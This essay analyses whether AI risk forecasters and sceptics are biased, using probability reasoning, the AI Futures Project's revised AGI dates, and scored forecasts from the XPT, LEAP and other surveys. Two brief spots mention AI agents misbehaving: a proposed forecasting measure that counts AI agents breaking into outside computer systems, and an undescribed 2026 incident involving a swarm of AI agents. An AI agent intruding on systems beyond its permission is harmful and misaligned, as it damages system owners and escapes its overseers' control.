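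Valentine's theory also implies that people feel distress first and then find arguments for it. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes alarm that followed an argument and then an event. Its author, a longtime LessWrong reader, found Yudkowsky's arguments for doom frightening and seemingly convincing in 2022, but the danger didn't feel very real until a 2026 incident with a swarm of AI agents that involved OpenAI and the software-sharing company Hugging Face. This is one person's account, however, and people whose feelings never changed have less reason to write a post.

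### A repaired version

A better test could still finish by January 2028. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* translates a different forecast, Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027, into milestones that people could check, and gives Redwood's own probability for them, about 6%. Valentine's accusation needs similar checkable milestones, plus a measure of distress.

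Suppose 200 people who write publicly about AI risk agree to take part under their own names. This answers Habryka's objection, because each person's forecasts count and nobody can decide later who spoke for the worried. They fill in a questionnaire about hardship in childhood. It can't cover infancy, so Valentine would have to accept it beforehand as a fair substitute. The organisers then compare the 100 people who report the most hardship with the 100 who report the least, after checking that the groups have similar jobs and have followed AI for about as long.

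One reader of Valentine's post suggested using a standard mood questionnaire instead. This would be easier, but an alarming forecast can put someone in a bad mood, whereas childhood hardship came before the forecasts.

In January 2027 everyone answers the same 20 numerical questions, all of which resolve by the end of the year. They might include the longest software task that AI can reliably complete, the revenue of the largest AI company, and the number of times AI agents break into outside computer systems, according to a named database. For each question, each person gives a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the organisers state whether a higher or lower result would be alarming.

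If the charge is true, the high-hardship group's numbers should prove too alarming more often than the other group's. For example, the expected gap might be 15 percentage points if the charge is true and zero if it is false, with chance typically moving the result by about 6 points (one standard deviation).

| Gap between the groups | Chance of this if the charge is true | Chance of this if it is false | Probability of the charge, starting from 50% |
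|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points or more | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| 5 to 10 points | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| Less than 5 points | 5% | 80% | 6% |

Valentine would agree to drop the charge if the gap was under 5 points, and his critics would agree to take it seriously if the gap was at least 10.

Valentine and his critics would each choose a judge, and those two would choose a third. The judges would settle disputed answers without knowing who gave which forecast. They would also cancel any question affected by a deliberate slowdown, which the rules might define as two leading companies each delaying a major training run by three months or more. Smaller delays would matter little because they would affect both groups about equally.

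The test would often miss a mild distortion. If the true gap were 5 points, the result would fall in the bottom row about half the time, and Valentine would have to drop an accusation that was partly right. The test would also miss a distortion that affects only forecasts about the distant future.

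## The charge that advanced AI is always just around the corner

Sceptics complain that forecasters have always put advanced AI a few years away. Valentine expected worried people to still be saying this in 2028. The charge of bias is that some forecasters need AI to be imminent, perhaps because this makes their work feel urgent, so they postpone the predicted date whenever it gets near.

Even an unbiased forecaster would often predict dates that turn out to be too early. The lists of missed dates that critics usually cite to support this charge are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

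### How unbiased forecasts move

If you know you will raise a probability next month, you should raise it today. This follows from Yudkowsky's conservation of expected evidence, because today's probability has to equal the weighted average of the probabilities you might hold next month.

The rule is about the average revision, so you can sometimes predict the direction of your next one. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. Their confidence will almost certainly rise to 100%, but there is a 1% chance that it will drop to zero, which makes the average change zero.

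If forecasters habitually expect advanced AI too soon, the probabilities they give for its arrival by a fixed date should fall on average as they revise them. Testing this takes many questions, each with a fixed event and deadline. The final move to 100% or 0%, when people learn the answer, has to count as a revision, because otherwise the test would leave out most of the large rises.

### Why the date recedes

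Suppose an invention that hasn't arrived yet always has a 10% chance of arriving in the next year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after 6.6 years is 0.9^6.6, or about 50%, so an unbiased forecaster's even-odds date is 6.6 years away. If a year passes and it doesn't arrive, that date moves one year later and is still 6.6 years away.

| Uneventful years so far | Even-odds date | Chance of arrival by the end of year 10 |
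|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 years from the start | 65% |
| 2 | 8.6 years from the start | 57% |
| 5 | 11.6 years from the start | 41% |
| 8 | 14.6 years from the start | 19% |

The forecast date keeps receding until the invention arrives, even though the forecaster makes no mistake. The probability that it arrives by year 10 also falls, but only while the invention hasn't arrived. At the start, the forecaster should see a 41% chance that the invention arrives within five years, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 59% chance that it doesn't, which would lower the probability to 41%. The weighted average is the original 65%.

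Anyone who looks back over old AGI forecasts sees only a history in which AGI hasn't arrived. In such a history, someone who says "six or seven years" out of habit would produce the same list of dates as someone who honestly believes AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year. The list therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't help us tell them apart.

A long enough wait counts against the forecast itself. If the annual chance of advanced AI arriving were 10%, the chance of 30 years passing without it would be only 4%. If the annual chance were 1%, the chance of such a wait would be 74%. A forecaster who still said 10% after 30 such years would need a good reason to think that the annual chance had risen.

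An unbiased forecaster can push a date back faster than time passes. Suppose you think AI is equally likely to be an easy problem, with a 20% chance of arriving each year, or a hard one, with a 2% chance. The date by which you give AI even odds of arriving is a little over eight years away. After five years without AI, you should give only a 27% chance that the problem is easy, and your even-odds date should be about 19 years away. That date is now 16 years later than your first one, though only five years have passed, and a critic with a list of your dates would ridicule the change.

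### Worry that people could see coming

Carlsmith's essay is about the opposite failing. Whenever a company releases a much better AI model, many people who had dismissed the danger from AI become worried. This is reasonable if the model surprised them. But if they had expected AI to improve about that much, they should have been worried already.

Carlsmith's example is GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Suppose someone is 80% sure it will be "scary smart". If it is, they will give a 50% chance of doom, and if it isn't, they will give 10%. Their probability of doom today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Yet while GPT-6 is still an abstraction, they might say 10%. Carlsmith thinks people's gut feelings respond to what they can see, and compares this to young men who know that war is terrible but enlist surrounded by flags and crisp uniforms.

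He found the mistake in his own work. He had published a 5% estimate of the chance of doom by 2070 and a 65% estimate of the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then, which implied only about an 8% chance of doom if such AI was built. When he imagined facing machines that were better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, so he decided that 5% was too low.

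You should think there is at most a 1/x chance that your probability of doom will ever become x times as large. If you give doom a 1% chance, you should think there is at most a 10% chance that you will ever give it 10%. Otherwise, the average of your possible future probabilities would be above your current 1%. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had once put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should allow at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

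This makes a useful test because nobody has to wait for the outcome. A researcher could ask people for their probability of an AI catastrophe, and then ask how likely they are to give a probability at least twice as high in 2030. Anyone who answers more than 50% has contradicted themselves. Waiting to see how many people's estimates double would be a weaker test, because people read the same news and one real surprise could move most of their estimates.

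Sometimes people should expect to become more worried before they become less so. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%, even though you will probably survive. Similarly, someone who thinks that AGI is likely, and that it carries a small risk, might reasonably become more worried for years as AGI gets closer. But the estimate in the boat example rises by only two percentage points, which wouldn't justify a jump to 50%.

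One objection is that fear close up may be less reliable than calm judgement at a distance. Carlsmith accepts that someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't expect a crash now just because they know they will expect one once they are on board. He still trusts his future self more about AI, because that self will have more information, but he calls this a judgement call. A foreseeable rise in worry therefore shows that a person's earlier and later forecasts are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Someone who thinks that fear of AI comes from anxiety would blame the later one.

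### Changing one's mind too much

A forecaster whose upward and downward revisions cancel out may still be unreasonable if they overreact to each headline and then reverse themselves. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) offers a test for this, based on the idea that people who learn something should, on average, become more certain. Someone who keeps changing their mind by large amounts without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise.

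Movement is the sum of the squared revisions to a forecaster's probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability, so it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For an unbiased forecaster, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

Their example is a person waiting to see whether two coins will both land heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the movement is 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

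The proof is one line of algebra. For a revision from p to q,

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The right side averages zero if the forecaster is unbiased, because they know p before the revision and p − q averages zero.

Now suppose that someone's probability of AGI by a certain date goes from 20% to 50%, back to 30%, and then up to 60%.

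| Forecast | Squared revision | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The forecaster changed their mind three times, for a total movement of 0.22. Their uncertainty rose from 0.16 to 0.24, so the fall in uncertainty is −0.08, and the excess movement is 0.22 − (−0.08) = 0.30.

That looks bad, but a single path is weak evidence of bias, because the equality holds only on average and an unbiased forecaster can easily receive three strong pieces of evidence that point in different directions. An earlier version of the paper by Augenblick and Rabin gives a formula for how much movement would be suspicious. For an unbiased forecast that starts at 20%, it implies at most a 5% chance that total movement will exceed about 2.2 by the time the question resolves. The path above has a tenth of that movement. The true threshold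 is probably lower, since the formula allows for the worst case, but even if AGI fails to arrive and the forecast drops from 60% to zero, the total will be only 0.58. For their main test, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 across all questions, which would take about 14 paths like this one.

The movement test is also poorly suited to checking the charge that AI is always around the corner, because it mainly detects a tendency to drift back towards 50%. If forecasters start too high and slide down, the test counts too much movement while they are above 50% and too little once they are below it. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who began at 60% when they should have begun at 50%, but then updated correctly. With 100 series of forecasts, the movement test detected a problem in only 6% of the simulations, about the rate of false alarms. A simpler test of whether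 the average revision was zero detected a problem in 52%.

Both methods need probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of expected values, however erratic, there is some situation in which an unbiased forecaster would very probably produce it. A series of expected arrival dates therefore can't show that a forecaster is biased unless we also know how uncertain the forecaster was. Even-odds dates are worse evidence, because an unbiased forecaster's revisions to them don't have to balance out on average, as in the example of the invention with a 10% annual chance.

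Ordinary forecasters also fail the movement test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, and found about 20% too much movement. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to have the same problem in the second half. The organisers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy, so they may have been less careful than professionals. Still, an AI forecaster with 20% too much movement would do no worse on this test than the average participant.

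### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, is an obvious target for the charge and one of the few groups that have published enough forecasts to test it. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have given for AGI since they began forecasting it, with their reasons for many of the changes.

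The project forecasts several milestones, and critics can easily think a forecaster has changed their mind when the forecaster is only talking about a different milestone. An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The project uses "AGI" to mean AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any kind of mental work. The table gives each forecaster's even-odds date.

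| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
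| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo's |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | during 2027 | during 2027 |

In the nine months after *AI 2027* appeared, both men moved their AGI forecasts more than two years later, which is what the charge would lead us to expect. They then moved them earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that their colleague Nikola Jurkovic also moved to later dates during 2025.

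Kokotajlo's earlier record doesn't fit the charge well. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which the project translates into even odds by roughly 2070. By December 2022 his even-odds date was 2027, and it stayed there until January 2025. Someone who always puts AGI four or five years away would have said 2029 by then. Lifland's date was 2060 in 2021, and by April 2025 it was 2031.

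Suppose a critic had predicted in April 2025 that 80% of Kokotajlo's revisions would be to later dates, compared with 50% for an unbiased forecaster. He gave later dates in August 2025, November 2025 and January 2026, and earlier ones in April, August and November 2026. Treating these revisions as independent gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6³ × 0.4³, or about 0.26. But each run of three partly reflects the same news, and counting each run as one observation gives 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. Both ratios are evidence against the charge, and the 50% figure is generous to the critic, since an unbiased forecaster's dates also slip when nothing happens. But this is only one man's record, and a ratio of 0.64 would lower a 50% probability that the charge is true only to 39%.

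Newspapers made the slippage in 2025 look larger than it was. The Guardian reported in an early 2026 headline that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project complained that several articles had compared the single most likely year in its old forecast, 2027, with an even-odds date or a typical model run in its new one. Some had also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the project's website calculated from Lifland's assumptions. The project accepted some blame because it hadn't published its older even-odds dates very prominently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had mentioned at the launch that Kokotajlo's date was already 2028 and the team had kept the scenario in 2027 partly because it would be "annoying to change".

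### Reasons for the revisions

The forecasters explained most of these revisions with evidence that other people can look up. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved the dates earlier because AI was improving at coding faster than expected. METR measures AI by its time horizon, the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long they take human experts. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long this takes to double from 5.5 months to four.

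Other reasons are less reassuring. Lifland moved his AGI date from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and recalls doing so at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner. His account clearly supports critics who blame forecasts on social circles, but it doesn't prove bias. Those people may have had good arguments, though Lifland doesn't mention any. In 2021 he had leaned toward later dates because he thought people interested in AI tend to expect it too soon.

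In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used three methods to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three, which made him slightly more confident, but he had chosen the inputs for each one. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. The agreement would be stronger evidence if a different person had independently chosen the inputs for each method.

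The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The project had previously been unclear about whether its dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, and some of its forecasters were already ignoring such slowdowns. Part of the apparent change between April and August may therefore come from forecasters answering a different question.

### Grading AI 2027

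Scored predictions are better evidence than revised ones, and *AI 2027* made many predictions that people could check. Lifland and Kokotajlo had graded progress at 65% and then 75% of the predicted pace. The August update replaced those grades with a range of 70% to 90%.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, as the charge implies, but not on every measure. It predicted that AI would score 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It expected a leading company to be worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value by October. However, it predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and the actual figure was higher, at about $20 billion.

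Other forecasters made similar mistakes. In a separate survey of AI forecasts, respondents predicted a score of 88% on the same coding test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. If people with no scenario to defend were also too optimistic about the coding test, that error is poor evidence that a forecaster has a special need to believe advanced AI is imminent.

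Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they averaged them. Averaging by category puts progress at between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, while averaging over individual predictions puts it at 75%. They preferred the first method, which gives the lower figures. Even at 65%, a development that the scenario placed two years away would arrive in about three. That is a real error, but a forecaster who always kept pushing the date back would be wrong by much more.

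### The surprise of November 2026

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues inferred from a METR report that AI was making AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large by November, even in its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions.

This error was the opposite of the one alleged. Forecasters who needed AI to be imminent would have expected such an acceleration, but these forecasters had almost ruled it out. The surprise also makes a large revision legitimate, because seeing evidence you gave a 4% chance can multiply another of your probabilities by up to 25 without inconsistency.

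A critic could reply that the forecasters seized on one exciting report. METR put the overall pace at about twice the historical rate but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, the forecasters have changed their forecast too much. They also tried several simpler methods of extrapolation, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

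Their new forecast has a deadline close enough to make it a good test. Suppose "likely" means a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, and a critic who thinks the forecasters always expect AI too soon gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the evidence favors the critic's view by a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. If it does, the evidence favors the forecasters' view by 0.60 / 0.05, or 12. A miss would therefore be moderate evidence for the critic, much weaker than headlines would suggest.

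### The LEAP panel's second answers

A few forecasters on one team are too small a sample to show how people in general revise their views. The LEAP panel is much larger, but few of its members could face this charge, since Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Panellists are more likely to be suspected of updating too slowly.

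In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026 and compared the answers of people who responded both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

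| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages combine many stable answers with some large moves in both directions. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their original answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. If those percentages describe the 264 experts and superforecasters, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 made a large move down. If a coin toss had decided the direction of each of these 69 moves, at least 40 would have been upward about 11% of the time.

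Nine months of news might justify only a small change in a forecast about 2040, especially for experts who already expected AI to matter about as much as electricity. To show that panellists changed their forecasts too little, someone would need to know how much an unbiased forecaster would have changed theirs.

A question in the same survey with a much nearer deadline gives stronger evidence. LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, so most of the growth the panel expected by December had happened within three weeks.

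The median expert also expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks only by 2030. Combined with the forecast for the end of 2026, this implies that the time horizon would double in about seven months, then take roughly two and a half to three years to double again. The medians may come from different people, and an expert could have reasons to expect a sharp slowdown. But the same pattern would appear if panellists had adjusted their short-term forecasts to recent progress but not their longer-term ones. Superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown.

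Whether forecasters update too slowly may depend on how strong the evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will overreact to routine model releases and underreact to results that should change their minds.

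LEAP could test for slow updating by asking about 2040 a third time. People who update slowly take in only part of the news at first, so those who raised their forecasts more than the rest of the panel in 2026 should do so again. Comparing panellists with each other removes the effect of news that moves everyone equally. Careless answers would produce the opposite pattern, because someone who happened to answer too high in 2026 would tend to give a lower answer the next time. A repeated rise among the same people would therefore be hard to dismiss as noise.

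## The charge that sceptics assume tomorrow will look like today

Enthusiasts often accuse AI sceptics of being unable to imagine a world very different from the present one. Disaster researchers study a similar failing called normalcy bias, a tendency to play down warnings and so underestimate how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be.

*Explain the challenges of evacuation in floods* describes interviews with citizens and officials about a severe flood. Most citizens had never seen widespread flooding and hadn't grasped the danger. One recalled thinking that people could survive by going up to the roof. Most managers couldn't imagine extensive damage either, and some departments put a few sandbags beside a damaged dam instead of evacuating their offices. Coming through one danger unharmed can also make people complacent about the next. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*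 recounts a study of aftershock warnings following the Loma Prieta earthquake in California, in which residents who had suffered little damage tended to assume that later threats would be limited too.

But people can have good reasons for reacting weakly to a warning. Drury, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Public behaviour in response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, accept that people commonly underreact in emergencies, but they attribute much of this to history and trust. People may see no point in preparing for an earthquake if their area hasn't had one for 100 years, and they ignore fire alarms because most alarms are false. False warnings had also made people doubtful before the flood. Someone who has heard decades of failed predictions about AI is in a similar position.

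Writing about panic, Drury and colleagues argue that a judgement made after an emergency that someone's fear was excessive doesn't describe what was in the person's mind, so it can't explain what they did. The same applies to complacency, because finding out that a forecast was too cautious doesn't tell us why the forecaster was cautious.

If normalcy bias explains sceptical forecasts about AI, those forecasts should predict too little change. A simple measure of this is the change a forecaster expected, divided by the change that occurred. Suppose the best AI score on a test is 20%. If someone forecasts 30% and the result is 60%, they expected a quarter of the change.

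If sceptics assume tomorrow will look like today, they should also expect too little change in other fields, since the bias isn't specific to AI. Those who expect the least change should also make the largest errors. This second prediction is almost useless as a test of bias within a single field, because if AI progress exceeds everyone's forecast, whoever gave the lowest forecast will have the largest error, whatever their reason for giving it. Testing it requires forecasts from several fields, including some in which little happened.

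### The XPT's questions about AI

Participants in the XPT predicted AI's scores on three tests, MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). They also predicted when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes.

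| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off each time, as we would expect if the charge were true. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about a 1 in 500 chance. That would be a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI.

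But the results weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models helped AI on all four questions. If the four results had to happen together or not at all, the chance of getting all of them could be as high as the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 3.7. The truth is somewhere between independence and complete dependence. The superforecasters were clearly too cautious about AI in 2022, but all four errors may have come from the same mistake.

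### Hydrogen, carbon capture and a rule that nothing changes

The XPT participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 32 times as much and the median expert 60 times as much.

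A person who assumes that tomorrow will look like today wouldn't greatly overestimate a new industry's growth. But the superforecasters did expect less change than the experts in both AI and climate technology, so they may well have leaned more towards the status quo. That lean made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, so the lean didn't make the superforecasters worse forecasters in general.

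Always predicting no change is the most extreme form of normalcy bias, yet the individual forecasters in the XPT failed to beat that rule. If their only fault had been predicting too little change, they would have beaten it, since even a small move in the right direction is better than none. The choice of questions, many of which were about rare events or slow trends, explains part of this result.

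Individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. "Tomorrow will look like today" could mean that things will stay as they are or that they will keep changing at the same speed, and these are very different predictions for a fast-moving technology. Anyone who makes the charge should say which one they think the sceptics believe.

Larger collections of forecasts don't show a general attachment to the present either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the combined forecasts implied, although the researchers found systematic errors in some very important areas. So a group could forecast most subjects reasonably well and still be consistently wrong about AI,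 but a general inability to imagine change probably wouldn't explain that.

### The LEAP panel

XPT participants had to finish forecasting a month before ChatGPT was released, which might explain why they underestimated AI progress. But LEAP's panellists, who began forecasting in 2025, also underestimated it.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored some of the panel's forecasts that October. Todd, himself a panellist, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers one of the same questions, about a set of hard programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro.

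| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Below 32% (most panellists) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
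| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All four forecasts were too low. Most forecasters also expected AI to be able to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and almost the only people who overestimated it were the heads of AI companies.

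Scoring the forecasts early exaggerates how one-sided the errors are. Of the questions in the table, only the one about work tasks had reached its deadline by October 2026. A record test score can't fall, so a forecast for December can prove too low in July, but nobody can be sure it was too high until the year is over. Anyone who scores such forecasts early will therefore find the underestimates first. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high, but that question was still open.

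The LiveCodeBench Pro result is also less dramatic than the percentages suggest. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the latest set had only 15 hard problems. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one of them, for a score of about 7%, so the median expert was forecasting roughly two solved problems. GPT-5.2 then solved five. But the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. (Todd gives an even higher best score, 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems.)

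Most panellists were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic growth or employment. This may have been luck, since people who always expect little change will sometimes be right. But questions on which little changed must still count in the sceptics' favour, just as FrontierMath counts against them.

### Famous problems in mathematics

The most striking error concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of the prize problems, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, so the median was about 28 years too late.

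Researchers who gave even odds of a solution by 2054 did not rule out one in 2026, 28 years earlier. If they had thought the chance was the same every year, they would have given about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. The early solution is therefore a surprise of about 1 in 25, but it doesn't prove that they couldn't imagine one.

LEAP asked a similar question in August and September 2025, though its conditions also allowed for AI giving a mathematician substantial help. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public as respondents. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists, and 97 worked at policy think tanks. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. If the yearly chance were constant, that would be about 6% in the first 12 months. Todd, who was much more optimistic about AI than most of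 the panel, gave only 7% by the end of 2027.

All of these people were surprised by the same event, so their errors aren't independent pieces of evidence. Todd's error also gives some reason to doubt the accusation. He was about as surprised as the sceptics, yet he thinks AGI might arrive by 2030, so he can hardly be accused of assuming that tomorrow will look like today.

### People who expected rapid change

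Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The forecasters overestimated progress on a well-known coding test and underestimated revenue. The organisers recruited them mainly through posts on X and a newsletter, so they already followed AI closely. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

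The last column below shows the change the median respondent expected as a percentage of the change that occurred. A figure under 100% means the respondent expected too little change.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of the change expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
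| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| Everyday computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 886% |

The respondents expected too little change on five of the seven questions, but they were almost exactly right on two of those five. Seven tosses of a fair coin would give five or more heads about 23% of the time. The group therefore shows no clear tendency to expect too little or too much change.

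In the same survey, people who thought machines would surpass humans at everything by 2030 tended to give higher forecasts for the tests than the others did. If the others had wrongly assumed that tomorrow would look like today, their forecasts should have been less accurate. They were slightly more accurate, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against the charge, because few respondents were sceptics by ordinary standards, and ninety per cent expected such machines by 2040.

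The FrontierMath forecasts are better evidence for the charge. The survey's respondents, answering around the start of 2025, gave a median forecast of 40% for the end of that year. Months later, most LEAP panellists still forecast less than 32%, even though their question was about a date a year further off. The panellists could have looked up everything the earlier respondents knew, so it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the result. They may not have looked, since LEAP asks economists and policy researchers about many subjects, whereas the survey's 421 respondents had volunteered to forecast AI.

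### Other explanations

Some forecasters had poor information because the revenue question gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, which relied on a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have multiplied the starting value by two or three. Three times the correct value would have been $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only about a fifth of the median respondent's error. The rest came from expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew 4.8-fold.

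Other errors came from specific arguments that turned out to be wrong. The largest underestimate of a test score was on Cybench, a hacking test. Some respondents had reasoned that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on it because doing so would bring unwelcome scrutiny. They were wrong about the companies, but they may have had no trouble imagining AI that was good at hacking.

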